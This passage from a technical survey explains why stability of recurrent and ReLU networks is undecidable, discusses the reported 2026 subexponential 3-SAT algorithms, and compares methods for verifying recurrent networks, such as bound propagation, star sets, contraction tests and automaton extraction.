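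Schilling and Zimmermann recount that Siegelmann and Sontag had already proved undecidability even for neurons whose output stays between 0 and 1. A network can fit an unlimited counter c into this range as the number 2⁻ᶜ, which halves whenever c grows by 1. This encoding requires exact arithmetic. In 32-bit floating-point numbers, the smallest positive value is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, so the counter would fail at 150. The proofs of undecidability therefore apply to the mathematical model of a network and not to the program that runs it.

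### Stability for every starting state

A simulated program follows one trajectory, but global stability concerns all of them, including those that start from states that don't represent any valid step of a program. Proving stability undecidable is therefore more difficult. Blondel, Bournez, Koiran and Tsitsiklis did so in 2001 for saturated linear systems,

x(t+1) = sat(A·x(t))

where sat replaces values above 1 with 1 and values below −1 with −1. Such a system is a recurrent network with clipped linear neurons and no constant inputs. No algorithm can decide for every matrix A of fractions whether all starting states converge to 0 and small disturbances stay small.

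Korda (2022), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, transfers this result to ReLU networks with the identity

sat(z) = max(0, z + 1) − max(0, z − 1) − 1

For z = 3, this gives 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, and for z = −3 it gives 0 − 0 − 1 = −1. Two ReLU neurons can thus replace each clipped neuron, so global stability is undecidable for linear systems with a ReLU controller. The same substitution turns the clipped network into a recurrent ReLU network with twice as many neurons, so stability is undecidable for recurrent ReLU networks too.

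This limits every method that searches for Lyapunov functions. Korda looks for polynomial ones and can raise their degree when the search fails. No algorithm can calculate in advance how high the degree needs to go. If one could, a failed search up to that degree would prove that the network is not stable, and the question would be decidable. The search can still succeed in practice, and Korda reports examples with up to 50 state variables and several hundred neurons.

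Stability can also be undecidable for systems with few state variables. *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (Löfberg, 2026) cites another result from the 2001 work, that stability is undecidable for continuous piecewise linear maps of three variables. The complexity of the program then goes into the number of regions and their coefficients.

Löfberg's own result concerns model predictive control (MPC), a common industrial method. At every step, the controller plans a sequence of actions that minimises a cost, applies the first action and then plans again. Stability is undecidable even for linear systems and plans of a single step. In one of Löfberg's constructions, the next state is z = 2Ax + u, the controller chooses the action u, and every entry of z must lie between −1 and 1. The controller minimises ‖u‖² + ‖z‖². Substituting u = z − 2Ax gives

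‖z − 2Ax‖² + ‖z‖² = 2‖z − Ax‖² + 2‖Ax‖²

The last term does not depend on z, so the best z is the permitted state closest to Ax, which is sat(Ax). The controlled system therefore behaves exactly like the saturated one. Restricting the starting states to the same box doesn't make the problem decidable.

In 1976, Vladimir Arnold asked whether an algorithm could decide the stability of continuous-time systems whose motion is described by polynomials. Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, prove that no algorithm can decide global stability once there are enough variables, even if every term has degree three. They checked the theorem in Lean 4.

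Their systems are not neural networks, but the result shows that an undecidable question can still have a proof for every "yes". Every stable system in their class has a Lyapunov function of a particular algebraic form, and an algorithm can test whether one of a given size exists. Trying larger and larger sizes will eventually prove any stable system stable, but the search never ends for an unstable one. For reachability in ReLU networks, the search instead never ends when the system is safe, which is the case a safety engineer wants to prove.

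### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness does not specify how slow an algorithm must be. To get more precise lower bounds, researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. Under this hypothesis, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2^(cn) in the worst case. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic produced refutations of the hypothesis in October 2026.

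According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. The algorithm also counts the solutions, and Anthropic formalised the result in Lean 4. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as a polynomial factor times

2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

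It works for SAT with any fixed limit on the number of literals per clause. The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. Ignoring the hidden constant and using base-2 logarithms, the factor multiplying n is still about 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ variables.

Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis are no longer supported, although Fortnow notes that they may still be true. The results on NP-, #P- and PSPACE-completeness and on undecidability never depended on it. P versus NP remains open.

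Many of the lost bounds still hold in a slightly weaker form under an older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to this assumption, under which no algorithm solves SAT on formulas of length L in time 2^(L^c) for any fixed c below 1. The new algorithms are consistent with the hypothesis. The paper shows that a translation from 3-SAT to another problem gives a lower bound for that problem too, with a loss that depends on how much the translation enlarges the input.

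The construction by Bridoux and colleagues turns a Boolean formula into a network that is only slightly larger, with one neuron per variable, one per clause and k more. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, finding a cycle of fixed period k in a network of N threshold neurons therefore takes at least about 2^(N^0.99) steps in the worst case.

In theory, the faster algorithm applies to sparse networks. If every neuron has at most d inputs, its fixed-point condition involves at most d + 1 variables, so clauses of d + 1 literals can express it without extra variables. For any fixed d, the algorithm can then find and count the fixed points of n neurons in subexponential time. Searching for cycles of a fixed period multiplies the number of variables by only a constant. But unrolling the network for T steps gives about T × n variables, so the algorithm is faster than trying all 2ⁿ starting states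 only if T grows more slowly than √(log n).

Fully connected networks have no such benefit. Without extra variables, a neuron with n inputs can need clauses of about n/2 literals, and the new algorithms require a fixed limit on clause length. Brunner and colleagues note that it is still unknown whether SAT with clauses of any length can be solved substantially faster than by trying all 2ⁿ assignments. Adding the inputs in binary keeps the clauses short, but the number of extra variables is proportional to n for each neuron and n² in total. Even n log n variables would be too many, as *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out for several graph problems.

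Large weights cause a similar difficulty. PARTITION is a special case of Subset Sum, and Fortnow says the new algorithm does not improve on existing methods for Subset Sum. Translating the problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables, so the best methods still take about 2^(n/2) steps. The networks in Floréen and Orponen's proof are therefore no easier to analyse than before.

Practical solvers have gained nothing from these algorithms so far. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment if the formula has fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. Anthropic's algorithm does better on sparse formulas. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* improves it and estimates that, with as many clauses as variables, it overtakes the best earlier counting methods at about 2⁴²⁰ clauses, which is far more than the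 roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

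## Other ways to verify recurrent networks, compared

Other verification methods trade some of an exact solver's precision or certainty for speed. Researchers developed most of them to check the output of a classifier or controller after a given number of steps, and only a few can prove anything about fixed points or cycles.

### Bound propagation

Bound propagation, which Hosseini and colleagues try before their MILP, can become less precise at every step. Take two ReLU neurons with a fixed point at (1, 1):

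```
next x1 = max(0, 0.6·x1 − 0.6·x2 + 1)
next x2 = max(0, 0.6·x1 + 0.6·x2 − 0.2)
```

Suppose both start between 0.9 and 1.1. Interval arithmetic gives each a range of 0.88 to 1.12 after one step and 0.856 to 1.144 after two. Every further step widens the ranges by 20%. At step 13 the sums could be negative, so the method can no longer rule out that a neuron switches off.

The network moves towards (1, 1), but interval arithmetic loses the relation between the two neurons' values. Linear bound propagation keeps it by writing each bound as a formula in the starting values. After two steps, neuron 1 is 1.72 − 0.72x₂ and neuron 2 is 0.28 + 0.72x₁, so both lie between 0.928 and 1.072. Each side of the box of possible states shrinks by 28% every two steps, which proves that every starting point in the original box converges to (1, 1).

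The formulas are exact here because both neurons stay active. If a neuron's sum can have either sign, the method encloses its output between two straight lines, which introduces an error. For example, a neuron might start at 0 and compute max(0, u − x), where the input u is an unknown constant between −1 and 1. Its value is max(0, u) after one step and 0 after two. The lines u/2 and u/2 + ½ enclose the first output, so the second sum is at most u − u/2 = u/2. The method can therefore prove only that the value after two steps is at most ½. In a longer run, the error from each step carries over to the next, which adds its own.

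The 2019 tool POPQORN applied linear bounds to recurrent networks. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) improved on it with the tool PROVER. The paper covers long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, in which learned gates control what each memory unit keeps, takes in and passes on. A gate multiplies two quantities, as in σ(x)·tanh(y), where σ is the logistic function, so the bounds are planes above and below a curved surface.

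PROVER samples 100 points on the surface and uses linear programming to find the closest plane below them. This plane may still cut through the surface between the samples, so PROVER calculates the largest violation exactly and lowers the plane by that amount. It also computes planes from four smaller regions and mixes all five by gradient descent to get the best bound on the final output. A weighted average of valid lower bounds is itself a valid lower bound, so this tuning can't make a proof unsound. In a small example, PROVER could prove with the closest planes only that the correct label's score minus its rival's is at least −0.11. The tuned mixture raised this bound to 0.01, which proves that the correct label scores higher.

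The error still accumulates over time. With disturbances of up to 0.01 in every pixel, PROVER certified 91% of handwritten digits for a 32-unit network that reads each image in four slices, but only 63% for one that reads it in seven. For a disturbance in the first of seven slices, PROVER took 65 seconds per image with the closest planes and 348 seconds with tuned ones, compared with 2,160 seconds for POPQORN. PROVER was the first tool to certify realistic speech classifiers, and the largest network in its tests had four layers of 256 units.

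### Splitting where the bounds are loose

More recent work by Lin and Hong (2026), *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, adds branching by splitting a neuron's range at zero when linear bounds fail. One split is enough in the example with the unknown input. If u is at least 0, the first output is exactly u and the second sum is 0. If u is at most 0, the first output is 0 and the second sum is u, which is not positive. The value after two steps is therefore 0 in both cases.

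Each split can double the number of branches, so it matters which neurons are split. Lin and Hong estimate how much each neuron influences the output, keep the five with the highest scores and split them from the earliest time step to the latest, because early errors affect every later step. Five levels of branching need at most 31 splits. A poor choice of neurons may waste these splits, but it can't lead to a proof of a false claim, because the proof has to succeed in every branch.

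They tested 50 inputs per network, increasing the disturbance until plain bound propagation failed and then trying refinement at that size. The inputs were photographs cut into strips and handwritten digits recorded as pen strokes. The table shows how many failures refinement turned into proofs:

| Input | ReLU, 16 neurons | tanh, 16 neurons | ReLU, 128 neurons | tanh, 128 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
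| Photographs, 8 steps | 24 of 43 | 35 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Photographs, 12 steps | 16 of 47 | 34 of 50 | 22 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| Pen strokes, 30 steps | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Pen strokes, 45 steps | 5 of 50 | 16 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

For LSTMs with 4 to 32 units, refinement succeeded in up to 38 of 49 cases where plain propagation failed in two-step runs, but in at most 15 of 50 in seven-step runs. These figures cover only the first disturbance size that plain propagation could not handle, so they are not overall success rates. Refinement helps less in longer runs because the same few splits remove a smaller share of the accumulated error. It always took longer than plain propagation, especially for tanh, where each branch needs new lines to bound the curve.

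### Sets of reachable states

Another approach computes all the states the network can reach. The polytope program for the 110-step decision task does this, and so does NNV, the toolbox compared with it, which describes the states by star sets. A star consists of variables, linear constraints on them, and a formula that gives the state in terms of them. Multiplying by the weights changes only the formula. If a ReLU neuron could be on or off, the star splits in two, and each half gets one more constraint. In the example with the unknown input, one star has x = u for u from 0 to 1, and the other has x = 0 for u from −1 to 0.

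Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023) prove in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* that this method is sound and complete for ReLU networks. In the worst case, the number of stars grows by a factor of 2ⁿ at every step, where n is the number of recurrent neurons. In tests on a small speaker-recognition network, ten of the 25 inputs still needed only one star after 20 steps. For another input, the number rose from 3 after five steps to 4,181 after 20, or about 62% per step. The 20-step check for that input took 378 seconds. On average, the exact method was about ten times as fast at 20 steps as the 2019 unrolling tool by Akintunde and colleagues.

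The tests also cast doubt on the invariant-inference tool by Jacoby and colleagues, which had reported that this network was robust for all 25 inputs. Tran and colleagues found counterexamples for 12 of them at 20 steps. Jacoby and colleagues compared the correct label only with the runner-up, which may explain part of the disagreement. But their tool still reported all 25 inputs as robust when Tran and colleagues raised the permitted disturbance from 0.01 to 1.

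An approximate version keeps the number of stars from growing by replacing each ReLU neuron whose input could be positive or negative with the triangle around its graph. It proved 2,463 of 2,850 claims about six larger networks. But it proved only 9 of 25 claims about 20 steps of a network with two layers of two recurrent neurons, and with two layers of four it took 509 seconds on average.

Hybrid zonotopes include binary variables, so a single set can represent many separate pieces. Thirty neurons that could each be on or off might require 2³⁰ stars, but they add only 30 binary variables to a hybrid zonotope. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* applies these sets to a loop in which one recurrent network models a machine and another controls it. The method does not build an unrolled network, but the set's description still gains four continuous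 variables, one binary variable and three equations each time a neuron could be on or off. An MILP solver must then check whether the set contains an unsafe state, so much of the difficulty moves to this check.

The user can limit the number of binary variables. The program ranks the uncertain neurons by the area of their triangles, which is −l·u/2 for a sum between l and u. A range of −4 to 4 scores 8, and a range of −1 to 1 scores ½. The program describes the highest-scoring neurons exactly and uses the triangle for the others. Reducing the limit makes the set larger and false alarms more likely.

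The main example is a pair of carts connected by springs, with 4 memory units in the model and 8 in the controller. Exact results over five steps needed only nine binary variables. The same description works backwards, and the program used it to find all starting states that reach an unsafe region at the fifth step. In a memory, a backward search from a small region around a stable state could map part of that state's basin of attraction.

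### Contraction and Lipschitz bounds

A contraction test can prove convergence without following the network from step to step. A network is a contraction if there is a factor ρ below 1 such that, for any two states x and y,

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ ρ·‖x − y‖

After t steps, the distance between two trajectories is at most ρᵗ times its initial value. With ρ = 0.9, the distance shrinks a thousandfold within 66 steps, since 0.9⁶⁶ is about 0.00095. Every trajectory converges to the same fixed point, so there are no cycles.

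ReLU and tanh never increase the difference between two values, so the distance between two states shrinks at every step if the norm of the weight matrix is below 1. The two-neuron network at the start of this section passes this test, although interval arithmetic failed on it. Its weights rotate the difference between two states by 45° and multiply its length by about 0.85. From any starting state, the network is therefore at least a thousand times closer to (1, 1) after 43 steps.

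The result can depend on how distance is measured. The earlier ReLU pair that computes max(0, 2x₂) and max(0, x₁/4) fails with ordinary distance, because it can double a difference in x₂. If differences in x₂ count three times as much as those in x₁, every step shrinks this weighted distance by at least a quarter. A semidefinite program, which is a convex optimisation problem with a matrix as its unknown, can search for a suitable weighting.

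A memory with several stable states fails the test under any weighting. If p and q are both fixed points, neither moves, so the distance between them can't shrink. A network with a cycle also fails, because two states on the cycle are as far apart after a full period as they were at the start. The test can still succeed close to one stable state. For the neuron tanh(2x), states between 0.9 and 1 stay in that interval after every update, and the slope there is at most 0.21. The difference between any two states in the interval therefore shrinks more than a thousandfold in five steps.

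A Lipschitz constant L limits how much a disturbance can grow. If L is 3, a disturbance of size 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.03. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025) calculate such a bound for a fixed number of steps. They unroll the network and replace each activation function with limits on its slope, which for tanh are 0 and 1. A semidefinite program then finds the smallest L it can prove from these limits. The bound covers errors in the starting state as well as in the inputs, which is useful for controllers that restart their network often.

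For a network that predicts the levels in a system of tanks, the proven L was about 1% above the largest sensitivity a search had found for short sequences, and about 30% above it for longer ones. Hamelbeck and Schiffer trained this network to be stable, because without stability L may grow without limit as the sequence gets longer. L also grows this way in networks that act as memories, such as the neuron tanh(2x), which settles near 0.96 if it starts just above 0 and near −0.96 if it starts just below. The two runs end up about 1.9 apart however close their starting points are, so no single L works for every number of steps.

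### Learning a small automaton

Some recurrent networks read sequences of symbols and accept or reject each one. A finite automaton does the same with a finite number of states, so a program can compare it exactly with a specification. In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020) learn an automaton that imitates the network and check it while they are still learning it:

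1. A learning algorithm runs the network on chosen sequences and proposes an automaton.
2. A model checker looks for a sequence that the automaton accepts but the specification forbids.
3. If there is one, the program runs the network on it. If the network accepts it too, the program has found a real error and stops. Otherwise, it uses the sequence to correct the automaton and returns to step 1.
4. If there is none, the program tests random sequences. If the network accepts one that the automaton rejects, the program corrects the automaton and returns to step 1. Otherwise, it reports that the property is satisfied.

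A reported error is certain, because the network accepted the forbidden sequence, but a report of "satisfied" is only statistical. If the network wrongly accepted 1 in 2,000 random sequences, the chance of missing them all in 15,200 tests would be just under 1 in 2,000. Rarer errors can remain, and sequences much longer than the samples are practically untested. The procedure may also run forever, because a recurrent network might accept a set of sequences that no finite automaton can describe.

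The method found errors in 109 of 138 test cases and took 21 seconds on average. Random testing alone found errors in 122 but took 92 seconds, and its counterexamples averaged 111 symbols instead of 11. Learning an automaton first and checking it only afterwards found 30 errors within the ten-minute limit.

Loops in the automaton can reveal families of errors. One network wrongly accepted the sequence abcee, and the automaton had a loop labelled abce. The network made the same error for every number of repetitions of the loop up to 100. This doesn't prove that the error occurs for every number of repetitions. A loop in the automaton also doesn't prove that the network has a cycle, because one automaton state can stand for many network states.

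### Estimating how often a property fails

Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, estimate how often a property fails rather than checking whether it ever does. Their agents use gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are similar to LSTMs, for memory. The values in an agent's memory when it reaches a particular place can vary with how it got there. Marzari and Marchesini estimate what share of these values leads to a bad action, such as moving into an obstacle. Calculating this share exactly is #P-hard.

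Most random memory values could never occur in a real run, so simple sampling gives misleading results. The method therefore records which values occur in each place during training, and trains a classifier to recognise possible ones. The method then draws random values, keeps those the classifier accepts, and checks the agent's action for each. The number of samples needed does not depend on the size of the network. About 10,400 accepted values are enough for an estimate within 2 percentage points, with a 0.05% chance of a larger sampling error.

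The largest navigation tests used a million random values:

| Grid | GRU units | Bound-based calculation with the classifier | Simple sampling | Sampling with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.43% (216 seconds) | 23.87% | 1.42% |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.01% (1,051 seconds) | 21.24% | 13.37% |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | Over 45 minutes | 4.94% | 0.79% |

Both kinds of sampling took less than 0.03 seconds. But for the largest grid, the stated margin of error is 2.61 percentage points, so an estimated failure rate of 0.79% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from zero to 3.4%.

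The classifier is a weaker part of the guarantee. On the largest grid, it was wrong on 1.64% of test examples and accepted about 13% of the random memory values. If its error rate were the same on random values, as many as one in eight of the accepted values could be impossible, which the stated margin does not account for. The method also gives every possible memory value the same weight, so a failure rate of 13% is not the chance of a collision in a typical run.

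### Spiking networks

A spiking neuron adds up its inputs in a potential that gradually leaks away. When the potential reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the potential returns to 0. If potentials are bounded whole numbers, as in Zhang's networks, the network has finitely many states, so a model checker can test claims written in temporal logic. Each state includes the potentials, so the network can have far more states than a threshold network with the same number of neurons.

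Proof assistants such as Lean can verify whole families of circuits. For example, a neuron with a single input whose weight is below the threshold can never fire twice in a row, because its potential resets to 0 after a spike and one input can't raise it to the threshold. If the weight is at least the threshold, the neuron repeats each input spike after a fixed delay. By induction, a chain of n such neurons delays a spike by n times that delay, for every n.

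### How the methods compare

The size of the largest network each method has handled is a poor guide to which method is best, because the benchmarks differ. PROVER handled a network of 1,024 LSTM units, but checked only small disturbances of particular inputs over a limited time. Dubrova and Teslenko's largest network had 52 binary elements, and they found every attractor from all 2⁵² starting states. The tests also differed in computers, time limits and the number of neurons that could be either on or off.

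| Method | Question answered | Time horizon | Activation | Guarantee | Largest case reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Which fixed points and cycles exist? How many flips are harmless? | Fixed, or unlimited once every attractor is listed | Threshold | Sound and complete | All attractors of 52 elements (Dubrova and Teslenko); 500 or more elements with a narrower question (Kochemazov and Semenov) |
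| SMT | Does a fixed point, cycle or bad state exist? | Fixed, or unlimited with an invariant | Threshold, ReLU, some smooth functions | Sound; complete for threshold and ReLU networks over a fixed time | 7 ReLU neurons over 110 steps, in more than 20 hours (SPACER) |
| MILP | As for SMT; also the largest or smallest possible value | Fixed, or unlimited with an invariant | Threshold, ReLU | Sound and complete over a fixed time, apart from rounding | Two layers of 32 neurons over 10 steps (Hosseini and colleagues) |
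| Linear bounds, with or without splitting | Can a small disturbance change the label? | Fixed | ReLU, tanh, LSTM gates | Sound, incomplete | 128 neurons over 45 steps (Lin and Hong); four layers of 256 LSTM units (Ryou and colleagues) |
| Star sets | Which states can the network reach? | Fixed | ReLU | Sound; the exact version is also complete | 8 recurrent neurons over 20 steps (Tran and colleagues); 7 over 110 steps in the decision task |
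| Hybrid zonotopes | Which states can it reach, and from where? | Fixed | ReLU | Sound; complete with enough binary variables | 12 memory units over 5 steps |
| Contraction test | Do all states converge to one fixed point? | Unlimited | ReLU, tanh | Sound, incomplete | — |
| Lipschitz bound | How much can a disturbance grow? | Fixed | Functions with limited slope | Sound upper limit, not always tight | A network that predicts tank levels (Hamelbeck and Schiffer) |
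| Automaton extraction | Does the network accept a forbidden sequence? | Any length, tested on samples | Any | Errors are certain; "satisfied" is statistical | LSTMs with up to 600 units per layer (Khmelnitsky and colleagues) |
| Probabilistic verification | For what share of memory values does the agent act badly? | One decision | Any | Statistical; depends on the classifier | Two agents with 32 GRU units each (Marzari and Marchesini) |
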